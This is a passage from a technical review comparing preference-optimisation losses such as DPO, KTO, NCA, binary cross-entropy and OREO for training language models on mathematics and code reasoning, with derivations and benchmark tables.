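| 70B, KTO | 57.0 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 58.4 |
| 70B, NCA | 61.5 | 63.4 | 38.9 | 59.0 |

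There is no row for DPO at 70B because that run failed when its implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity. At 7B, DPO hurt performance most on code, where accuracy on LeetCode problems fell from 20.0% to 8.3%. Training with any of the three losses raised the 7B model's score on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark, from 7.15 to 7.38, so DPO's problem was specific to reasoning.

The comparison is stronger evidence that DPO did harm than that KTO and NCA helped much. Most of KTO and NCA's gain in the overall average at 7B came from the two multi-turn tests, in which a model can correct itself after feedback. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gain partly to the dataset, because the supervised stage had used only single-turn data. On the other ten tests, KTO gained 0.8 points on average and NCA 0.3, while DPO lost 3.3. KTO lowered the code average by four points at 70B, and NCA lowered LeetCode accuracy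 from 20.0% to 14.4% at 7B.

Chen and colleagues compared DPO and NCA on the same data mixture, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the larger Mixtral 8×7B. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks and the individual results for four of them. GSM-Plus and SVAMP contain school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains tasks that involve writing short Python functions.

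| Model and loss | Average | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 24.5 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 28.1 |
| 7B, DPO | 25.5 | 12.1 | 34.1 | 6.4 | 31.7 |
| 7B, NCA | 35.7 | 32.3 | 65.3 | 11.7 | 26.8 |
| 8×7B, start | 56.3 | 57.6 | 85.9 | 40.1 | 61.0 |
| 8×7B, DPO | 50.1 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 35.3 | 47.6 |
| 8×7B, NCA | 57.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 62.8 |

The 8×7B model gives the cleaner comparison because it had already gone through supervised training on UltraInteract's correct answers. The 7B model had received only chat training, so much of its 11-point gain under NCA probably came from seeing worked solutions of this kind for the first time, which ordinary fine-tuning can also teach. The supervised Eurus 7B model, which also started from Mistral 7B, scored 82.2% on SVAMP and 32.6% on MATH before any preference training.

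The second study is not an independent replication. Lifan Yuan and Ganqu Cui co-wrote both papers, and Chen and colleagues adopted the Eurus recipe, with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every loss. Using the same settings does not necessarily make the comparison fair, since the losses respond to β differently and DPO is sensitive to the learning rate. The grid search in which DPO collapsed at some settings covered eight values of β, from 0.0003 to 1, and five of α. However, it used chat data, so it does not show how well a tuned DPO would have done on UltraInteract.

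### How a chosen answer can lose probability

Yuan and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of the better (chosen) and worse (rejected) answers in each pair during the 7B runs. The rejected answers' rewards kept falling under all three losses. The chosen answers' rewards rose under KTO and NCA but fell below zero under DPO, meaning the model had become less likely to write the correct answers than before.

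The DPO loss can improve while this happens because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The table compares two ways of widening the gap to 3. The NCA column uses the paired form of the loss, with α close to zero.

| | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | DPO loss | NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
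| Both fall | −2 | −5 | 0.05 | 2.19 |

DPO's loss is the same in the last two rows, while NCA's rises when the rewards of both answers fall. With β at 0.1, a reward of −2 means that the chosen answer is e^20, or about 485 million, times less probable than it was. Over a 400-token answer, this averages to a drop of only about 5% in probability per token.

This explains why DPO tolerates the fall. It doesn't explain why the fall happens, since every DPO update pushes the chosen answer up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The reason is that both pushes act on the same parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

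chosen: g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative. But the chosen answer's log-probability falls whenever g⁺·g⁻ is greater than g⁺·g⁺. Suppose g⁺·g⁺ is 1, g⁻·g⁻ is 4 and g⁺·g⁻ is 1.5. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected one's by −2.5, so the gap grows by 2.

The chosen answer's probability can fall when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. *ChainPrune* (2026) attributes a decline in reasoning to this effect, known as gradient entanglement, after training with DPO and SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, on pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one. This is consistent with the condition above, because a longer rejected answer sums contributions from more tokens and so tends to have a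 larger gradient.

The fall can occur despite a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer truly wins its comparisons more often than the model predicts. A correct answer always beats an incorrect one, so the theorem implies that its probability should always rise. But in the theorem DPO does not update answers that are missing from the dataset, whereas in a real network a change to one answer's probability affects others.

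Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement" and show that it occurs even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and variants such as "yes" became more likely. They call this benign because the new answers are as good as the old. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. They call this catastrophic because "Yes" means the opposite of the preferred answer.

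To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues sum the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, giving H⁺ for the chosen answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. Their score is H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺, which has the same form as the condition on the gradients above. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512. The higher a subset's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor of these changes.

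Sampling the pairs from the model being trained does not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to move away from one refusal and towards a very similar one. Using a checker to pair only correct answers with incorrect ones avoids this particular mistake, but the two answers can still be nearly identical as text.

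*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that the fall in the chosen answers' implicit reward is inevitable, but KTO and NCA raised that reward in the Eurus runs. The argument is that log( π / π_ref ), averaged over answers from the reference model, equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which cannot be positive. If the chosen answers are typical of the reference model, as they should be after supervised training on them, their average implicit reward cannot rise above zero. The Eurus runs followed such training, but the argument does not rule out their result. It concerns an average over everything the reference model might write, and the chosen answers in a training set are a finite selection that excludes wrong ones.

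### Why the fall may matter more for reasoning

Yuan and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of the chosen answer does little harm in chat, where many replies are acceptable. Reasoning problems have far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so the lost probability is more likely to go to an incorrect answer.

This argument does not show that the fall in the likelihood of chosen answers extends to other correct answers, as it must to reduce accuracy. A model's accuracy on a problem is the total probability of all its correct answers, and any single long answer contributes almost nothing. If each of 400 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so losing it entirely would not matter. *DPO-Shift* (2025) provides some evidence that the fall spreads, reporting that DPO also sharply lowered the likelihood of chosen answers in a held-out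 test set.

Two further mechanisms could make the effect worse in mathematics. One is DPO's incentive to keep widening the gap between the correct and incorrect answers. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that when one answer is certain to be better, this incentive drives the probability of the incorrect answer to zero whatever the value of β. Incorrect solutions share many tokens with correct ones, so this can damage steps that the model needs. The damage has to come from the part after the solutions diverge, where they still use similar algebra and phrasing, because the two gradients cancel exactly over an identical opening.

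The other mechanism is the "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer except the one that was already most likely. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Pushing down one of the unlikely tokens raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token's score rises 18 times as much as the remaining unlikely token's. When the scores are rescaled into probabilities, that unlikely token becomes less probable than before, although no training example penalised it. If it began the correct step and the most likely token began a wrong one, training against a different mistake has made the model less likely to take the correct step.

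### Keeping the chosen answer probable

Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer drops below its original probability:

L = −log σ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ − λ · max(0, −r̂⁺) )

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen reward is positive. With the rewards of −2 and −5 in the last row of the earlier table, a λ of 5 would raise the loss from 0.05 to 7.0. Pal and colleagues linked the problem to pairs that differ in only a few tokens, which are common in mathematics. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance does not predict displacement, which is evidence against that as a general explanation, but they tested it on chat data.

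A simpler remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term, −λ · log π(y⁺|x), to the DPO loss, which always pushes the probability of the chosen answer up. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores worked better, raising refusals further. However, discarding 95% of the data would be a drawback where correct answers are scarce.

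*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines a likelihood term on the chosen answer with a penalty that stops the rejected answer's tokens from becoming extremely improbable. It also stops widening the gap between the two answers once the gap reaches a fixed margin. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, against 5.15 for DPO. Removing the likelihood term reduced the score to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one component. That drop would be expected if the falling likelihood of chosen answers were a real problem, but it is limited evidence about DPO because SLIME has no reference model, and the likelihood term may be replacing the restraint that a reference model gives DPO. Afanasyev and Iov also trained only on UltraFeedback and tested only on chat benchmarks.

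*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising the likelihood of the better answers did not consistently improve the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models that gave the better answers the highest likelihood and the worse answers the lowest were not the best performers. The experiments measured general answer quality, so they don't contradict a claim about reasoning alone.

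### Testing the explanation on mathematics

Yuan and colleagues' evidence that the chosen reward matters is weak. In the 7B runs, the final chosen reward was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO, and their average scores followed the same order. Two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six. The order of the scores also depends on the benchmarks, since NCA did slightly better than KTO on the five mathematics tests. The three losses also differ in more than how they treat the chosen answer.

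They also found some indirect support when they trained a separate reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. They added a term to its loss that pushes scores for correct answers above zero and scores for incorrect answers below it. Without this term, accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 87.0% to 77.5%. Absolute labels therefore seem to carry information about reasoning that comparisons miss, although a reward model has no answer probabilities that could fall.

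Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, ran a more direct test. They sampled incorrect answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct each one with as few edits as possible. This gave about 4,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was the model's own and the chosen answer stayed close to it. They then trained the model on these pairs with different losses:

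| Training | Loss | Average on six mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.8 |
| DPO | −log σ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ ) | 46.9 |
| Binary cross-entropy | −log σ( r̂⁺ ) − log σ( −r̂⁻ ) | 51.5 |
| Binary cross-entropy with a shift (BCO) | the same, with δ subtracted from both rewards | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | −log π(y⁺) | 50.5 |
| Chosen reward only | −log σ( r̂⁺ ) | 45.3 |

Binary cross-entropy scores each answer separately, as NCA does for pairs, but lacks NCA's term limiting how far the chosen answer's reward can rise. Lin and Han interpret BCO's δ, a running average of the rewards, as a stand-in for the missing β log Z(x). Under DPO, the chosen reward stopped growing while the rejected reward fell steeply, and accuracy barely changed. Training on the same pairs with the two losses that score answers separately raised accuracy by about five points.

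This supports the hypothesis better than the Eurus runs do, because the mixture contained no chat data and there was no obvious difference in style between correct and incorrect answers. However, the evidence comes from one model and a small dataset, and Lin and Han were promoting the separate losses. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 competition problems each, and without them binary cross-entropy's lead over DPO shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.5. DPO also did no harm here, and it improved the model's play at Connect 4, a game outside the training data, from 10.9% to 31.8%.

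The last row of the table shows that a high chosen reward is not enough to improve accuracy. The loss in that run fell almost to zero, which requires high chosen rewards, yet accuracy ended 1.5 points below the starting model's. Lin and Han explain that the incorrect answers share most of their tokens with the correct ones, so making the correct answers more likely made the incorrect ones more likely too. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct answers had the same side effect and still gained 3.7 points. Part of the difference may be that the model learns little from an answer under the reward-based loss once that answer's reward is high.

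Lin and Han also tested the effect of where the chosen answers came from, which the UltraInteract studies could not separate from the effect of the loss. They trained with BCO on 2,000 pairs. The average was 49.0% when the chosen answers were Gemini's edits of the model's own attempts, but 44.1%, lower than the untrained model's, when Gemini wrote them from scratch. That difference is about as large as the one between DPO and BCO, and it arose with a loss designed to raise the chosen answer's reward. UltraInteract's chosen answers also came from other models, so improving its results may have required more than a better loss.

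Answers from a stronger model can still work if the trained model already writes in a similar way. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied the NCA loss to a 32-billion-parameter model, with chosen answers from DeepSeek-R1 and rejected answers from the model itself. On hard mathematics problems, this worked better for them than taking both answers from the model. After this training, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and fell from 64.3% to 63.4% on the 2025 edition, a change within the roughly one-point variation between their evaluations. Their model had already trained on more than 70,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, so the chosen answers were much closer to its own writing than Gemini's were to Qwen3-8B's.

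## Training on correct and incorrect answers that are not paired

Neither KTO nor binary cross-entropy on the implicit reward needs paired answers. KTO did well in the Eurus runs, although the answers it trained on there were paired, and binary cross-entropy was one of the losses that beat DPO in Lin and Han's experiment. Both losses could in principle use groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect. DPO and GRPO can't learn from such groups because they rely on comparing better answers with worse ones.

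### The KTO loss

KTO borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. In *KTO*, the outcome is the answer's implicit reward r̂, and the reference point depends on a number z₀. The value of an answer is

v = λ_D · σ( r̂ − βz₀ ) if the answer is desirable

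v = λ_U · σ( βz₀ − r̂ ) if the answer is undesirable

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones. Training reduces the loss by raising the implicit rewards of desirable answers above βz₀ and lowering those of undesirable answers below it.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. If the dataset has n_D desirable and n_U undesirable answers, *KTO* recommends keeping λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With one correct answer for every ten incorrect ones, λ_D should be between 10 and 15 if λ_U stays at 1.

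In DPO, the other answer in the pair is the point of comparison. KTO replaces it with z₀ = KL( π ‖ π_ref ), the average of log( π / π_ref ) over the policy's own answers. In theory this is a good replacement. Under the best policy, r̂ = r − β log Z(x). Averaging over that policy's answers gives βz₀ = E[r] − β log Z(x), so

r̂ − βz₀ = r − E[r]

The unknown Z(x) cancels without a second answer, leaving how much better the answer was than expected. This requires a separate z₀ for each prompt. In the earlier example, where β = 0.5, βz₀ would be 0.20 for the hard prompt and 0.03 for the easy one.

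Sampling from the policy to measure z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched prompts and answers. It takes a small batch and shifts the answers by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with answer 2, prompt 2 with answer 3, and the last prompt with answer 1. It averages log( π / π_ref ) over these pairs and replaces a negative result with zero. KTO uses this z₀ for every answer in the batch. Each prompt's own answer would be a poor sample of what the policy normally writes, because people often chose these answers for being especially good or bad.

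KTO's shared estimate, z₀, cannot adjust to the difficulty of each prompt. However, the label determines whether KTO raises or lowers an answer's probability, and an error in z₀ changes only the strength of that update, because the training code treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient.

### Binary cross-entropy on the implicit reward

Binary cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a classifier to answer yes or no. With l = 1 for a correct answer and l = 0 for an incorrect one, it is

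L_CE = −[ l · log σ(r̂) + (1 − l) · log( 1 − σ(r̂) ) ]

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the group behind UltraInteract, gives the same formula without its minus sign. Minimising that version would make correct answers less likely.

Here the point of comparison is zero, the implicit reward of an answer that the policy and the reference model find equally likely. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a connection to DPO. For any correct and incorrect answer,

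−log σ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ ) < −log σ( r̂⁺ ) − log σ( −r̂⁻ )

The left side is DPO's loss, log(1 + e^(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺)). The right side is the cross-entropy of the two answers, log[(1 + e^(−r̂⁺))(1 + e^(r̂⁻))]. The product inside this logarithm expands to 1 + e^(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) plus two more positive terms, e^(−r̂⁺) and e^(r̂⁻), so the right side is always larger. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss.

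The upper bound is loose when the two extra terms are large. Jung and colleagues tighten it by subtracting a number δ from both rewards, which leaves DPO's loss unchanged. For a single pair, the best δ is halfway between the two rewards. Without pairs, they use the halfway point between the average reward of all good answers and that of all bad ones, and update it as a running average. BCO, the loss that did best in Lin and Han's test, uses this shift.

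KTO and cross-entropy differ most on answers that the model currently gets badly wrong. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down an incorrect answer, as a multiple of β, with z₀ = 0 and λ_U = 1:

| Implicit reward of the incorrect answer | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Cross-entropy gives its largest gradients to incorrect answers that have become much more likely, whereas KTO gives them almost none. *KTO* presents this as a possible advantage with human feedback, since such answers may be mislabelled, but also warns that the model may fail to learn from difficult examples. In mathematics, where a program can check answers with fewer labelling mistakes, this disadvantage may well outweigh the advantage.

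### Learning from an all-wrong group

If a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, KTO and cross-entropy both make all eight answers less likely, because each answer's own label determines the direction of its update.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. The probability removed from the eight wrong answers may go to another wrong answer, and the squeezing effect described earlier favours whatever was already most likely. An all-correct group provides answers to imitate, but the model has less to gain from it. If the model already solves a problem 90% of the time, the total probability of its correct answers can rise by at most 11%, from 90% to 100%.

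The theory also has a gap, because the inequality above applies to a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. Averaging the correct and incorrect answers separately gives the same total only if their prompts follow the same distribution. In reasoning data the distributions differ, because most incorrect answers come from hard problems and most correct answers come from easy ones.

To correct for this, Jung and colleagues weight each bad answer by the estimated odds that an answer to its prompt is good. A small classifier estimates these odds from the text of the prompt. For mathematics, an accurate classifier would give p/(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on the problem. The weight is then 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.11 at 10%, and zero for a problem the model never solves. The correction would therefore restore the link to DPO by again discarding groups in which every answer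 is wrong.

### Tests with missing partners

*KTO* tested the effect of having fewer desirable than undesirable answers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a mixture of three human-preference datasets. It split the pairs into single answers and randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable ones. With 90% of them discarded, there was one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, and most undesirable answers had no partner. With a weight of 13.33 on desirable answers (λ_D) and 1 on undesirable ones (λ_U), KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

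DPO was a weak baseline here. In another comparison in the same paper, preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that KTO can work despite a large imbalance if the weights compensate for it.

A second test kept just one answer per prompt. *KTO* trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the reply in the dataset:

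| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 60.0 |
| KTO on all answers | 65.2 |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 63.1 |

The third run used 72% less data than the second. One-answer KTO clearly did not do much worse than DPO, but the 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.6 points, too wide to establish that it did better.

One model's accuracy on GSM8K was 39.0% before training on UltraFeedback, 40.0% after training on it with DPO, 53.5% with KTO, and 50.0% with KTO using one answer per prompt. Every GSM8K figure in this comparison is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used only 200 problems. If so, KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO is probably real, but the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of KTO could easily be due to chance, as could the four points KTO lost when z₀ was fixed at zero.

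KTO was also sensitive to its weights and value function. On UltraFeedback, which has equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, raising λ_D, the weight on desirable answers, from 1 to 2 cut accuracy on GSM8K to 43.0%. A version with a logarithm in the value function, which makes the loss close to cross-entropy measured from z₀, scored 42.5%. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so KTO's accuracy on GSM8K may reflect its tolerance of doubtful labels more than any strength in mathematics.

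All these tests removed partners at random, so the good and bad answers still came from similar prompts. Jung and colleagues tested answers from less similar prompts by training a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model on two UltraFeedback tasks, one of which supplied mostly good answers and the other mostly bad ones. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds, KTO made the model worse than its starting point on the task that supplied mostly bad answers. Cross-entropy with the shift but without the weights also made it worse, but adding the weights improved the model.

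This is a concern for reasoning, where developers most want the model to learn the problems for which the data has only wrong answers. However, the experiment used chat-style prompts and a small model, and its two tasks differed in kind as well as difficulty.

### Paired and unpaired answers to the same mathematics problems

Yuan and colleagues came closest to a controlled test on reasoning. They took about 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract, sampled eight answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and checked which were correct. They then trained the same model with four losses. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO and NCA, but left the answers unpaired and in unequal numbers for KTO and cross-entropy.

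They wanted reward models rather than better problem solvers. An ordinary outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Training a process reward model usually requires a label for every step, but the implicit reward provides step scores without them. It is a sum over tokens,

r̂ = Σ_t β log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

so one can stop the sum at any point. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum up to token t equals

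q_t = β log E[ exp( r̂ / β ) ]

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. The proof splits each finished answer's probability ratio into a part for the tokens so far and a part for the rest. The average of the second part is Σ π_ref · (π / π_ref) = Σ π = 1, which leaves only the first. A step's score is the change in q_t across it.

The result holds for any loss that trains the implicit reward, but it only describes what the model has learned, so if the model scores whole answers poorly, its step scores will also be poor. The choice of β also matters because q_t approaches the ordinary average of r̂ when β is large and its maximum when β is small.

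Yuan and colleagues tested the reward models by using them to rank three other models' answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each answer was ranked by its lowest step score. The answers came from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which solved 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems in single attempts. The reward model picked one answer out of 4, 16 or 64, and the table gives its average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and number of answers. The last column gives the trained models' own accuracy on MATH500.

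| Training loss | Answers | Picking the best answer (%) | Solving directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | Paired | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | Paired | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Unpaired | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Cross-entropy | Balanced within each problem | 49.0 | – |
| Cross-entropy | Balanced over the whole dataset | 47.8 | – |
| KTO | Unpaired | 45.7 | 46.6 |

For the untrained model, the score was its plain log-probability, since its implicit reward is always zero.

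The DPO and cross-entropy runs differ in both loss and data, and the balanced runs help separate the two effects. Giving cross-entropy equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to each problem raised its score by 0.6 points, about a third of the gap to DPO. Balancing only the overall totals, by randomly dropping answers of the more common kind, lowered the score by 0.6 points. The gain therefore came from having both kinds of answer for the same problem.

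The effect was larger than average when the 70-billion-parameter model supplied 16 or 64 candidates. Reward models trained with KTO, unbalanced cross-entropy and cross-entropy balanced over the dataset all reached about 67%, while those trained with DPO, NCA and cross-entropy balanced within each problem reached between 71% and 73%. One possible reason is that a model trained on one-sided groups can lower its loss partly by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same problem. Balancing within each problem removes that incentive. However, with the weakest generator, Mistral 7B, the same balancing lowered the score by 1.5 points.

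Cross-entropy had a clear advantage when there were few training answers per problem. With only one, it still produced a reward model that improved on the single-attempt accuracy of all three generators. DPO did badly with two answers per problem, partly because both often have the same label. Cross-entropy also did best when Yuan and colleagues combined the reward model with voting by adding up the scores of all candidates that reached the same final answer.

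### Why the best reward models solved fewer problems

The models ranked very differently as problem solvers than as reward models. The model trained with DPO was the best reward model, but it solved little more than half as many problems as before training. Only the model trained with KTO, which was the worst reward model, did not lose accuracy.

DPO can make both correct and incorrect answers far less likely. This can hurt a model used to solve problems, because it has to generate the answers itself. A reward model can still work, because it only has to score correct answers above incorrect ones.

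The settings probably made the damage worse. Yuan and colleagues chose β = 0.05 by experiment for their reward models and report no separate tuning for problem solving. At this value, an implicit reward of −2 means an answer has become e^40 times less likely, compared with e^20 at β = 0.1. DPO did far less damage to mathematics in the Eurus runs, which used β = 0.1, and cross-entropy raised accuracy in Lin and Han's experiment. Neither loss always ruins a model, then, although those experiments also used different data and models.

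KTO's result may mean that its training changed the model very little. Its reward model was no better than the untrained model's own log-probabilities, and its 1.4-point gain in problem solving amounts to only seven problems out of 500. *KTO* recommends a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. If Yuan and colleagues used one rate for all four losses, KTO would have changed the model least.

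Training with each loss on these same answers, at several values of β and several learning rates, would settle the question. Until someone does this, the last column is poor evidence that KTO is the best of the four for training a problem solver, though it does provide good evidence that a reward model's quality does not predict its ability to solve problems.

### Updating the reward model during online training

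Using separate models for the two jobs can avoid the conflict. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), trains a policy online alongside an implicit reward model. The policy samples answers, a checker marks them, and the reward model learns from these marks with a cross-entropy loss. The policy then learns from both the marks and the reward model's scores for individual tokens. Both models can start from the same supervised model, so PRIME doesn't require training a reward model beforehand.

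According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are wrong, the checker's part of the advantage is zero, as in GRPO. But the reward model can still learn from the labels, and its token scores can differ between the answers.

PRIME started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and improved on the supervised version by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. That figure includes any gain that online training with the checker alone would have produced, so it does not measure how much the implicit reward contributed.

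*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) returns to paired data. It trains a similar online reward model for agents, which act over many turns, but uses DPO's loss on two attempts at the same task. The paper notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is a plain success or failure. A paired loss requires only a ranking of the two attempts, but attempts with equal scores again provide no training signal.

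### Labels for single steps and functions

Step-KTO applies the KTO loss to whole answers and also to each step. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, had Llama 3.1 70B mark every step right or wrong, and checked the final answers by rule. They trained in rounds, sampling eight new answers per problem from the latest model each time. Their DPO baseline, IRPO, adds a fine-tuning term on the correct answer. These are the accuracies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500:

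| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | 53.4 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| KTO | 53.4 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Step-KTO | 53.4 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

KTO was behind IRPO after one round but five points ahead after three. This suggests that KTO can improve a model's mathematical problem solving, and that a comparison after a single round may not show this. After the only round of training for two 70-billion-parameter models, KTO led IRPO by 1.2 points on one model and tied on the other.

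However, the experiment does not test learning from unpaired answers. To make the comparison fair to the paired methods, Lin and colleagues used at most two correct and two incorrect answers per problem. They dropped problems with only correct answers, and when all eight answers to a problem were wrong, they added the reference solution as a correct one. They also say it is unclear whether Step-KTO would work if the model almost never produced a correct answer or a valid step.

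*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to programming. A larger model split each reference solution into functions and wrote tests for each function. The model in training then filled in the functions, and the tests showed which ones worked. Replacing the functions that failed with the reference versions fixed 74.9% of the failing programs, while replacing the same number of working functions fixed only 1.2%.

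A single failing program can thus provide both positive and negative labels, even if every other attempt at the problem also failed. But the labels need to be accurate. When they came from GPT-5.4 mini instead of the tests, they matched the test results for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the working ones, and training on these labels gave worse results.

The improvements in coding were small. On BigCodeBench Hard, which has 148 problems, function labels helped the three models solve one or two more problems than ordinary KTO did, and KTO solved at most one more than DPO. But function labels stayed ahead of KTO across three random seeds on both BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench. Nechnech and colleagues also kept at most one passing and one failing sample per problem, so they too did not test the benefit of using every answer from an all-wrong group.

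## Offline reinforcement learning that needs no pairs

KTO and binary cross-entropy compare each answer with a reference point that doesn't depend on how hard the prompt is. Offline reinforcement learning also trains on a fixed set of scored answers. Some of its methods estimate a separate reference point for each prompt, while others use none and just raise the probability of correct answers and lower that of incorrect ones.

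### OREO: learning the missing constant

OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization) trains a second network to predict the quantity that DPO cancels by subtraction. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, treat every token as a decision. Let s_t be the prompt plus the tokens written so far. V(s_t) is the reward that the best policy can still expect from that point, minus the KL penalties still to come. The best policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

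V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) = r_t − β log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

The reward r_t is zero until the last token, where it is 1 if the answer is correct. Adding up the equation over a whole answer cancels the values in between and leaves

V(x) = r(x, y) − r̂(x, y)

DPO's derivation began from r = r̂ + β log Z(x), so V(x) is β log Z(x). In the earlier example with β = 0.5, V(x) is 0.25 for the hard prompt and 0.95 for the easy one. OREO's value network predicts V(x) from the prompt, so OREO doesn't need a second answer to cancel it. When a prompt has only one answer, the network can use what it has learned from similar problems to estimate V(x).

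Training minimises two squared errors at every token. The value network moves V(s_t) towards the final reward minus the implicit reward of the remaining tokens. The policy adjusts the current token's log-ratio to reduce the same mismatch, and a small KL penalty stabilises training. At the first update every log-ratio is zero, so the value network is learning how often answers succeed from a given point. Once its estimates are accurate, the policy update to each token's log-probability is proportional to r − V(s_t). If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, r − V(s_t) at the first token is +0.9 for a correct answer and −0.1 for an incorrect one.

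The push also varies within an answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the predicted value fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after a wrong step in a school word problem. Tokens after such a mistake are pushed down less than the mistaken step itself, because failure was already likely. Correct early steps in a failed answer are pushed down too, but successful answers that contain them push them back up. DPO, by contrast, multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same factor.

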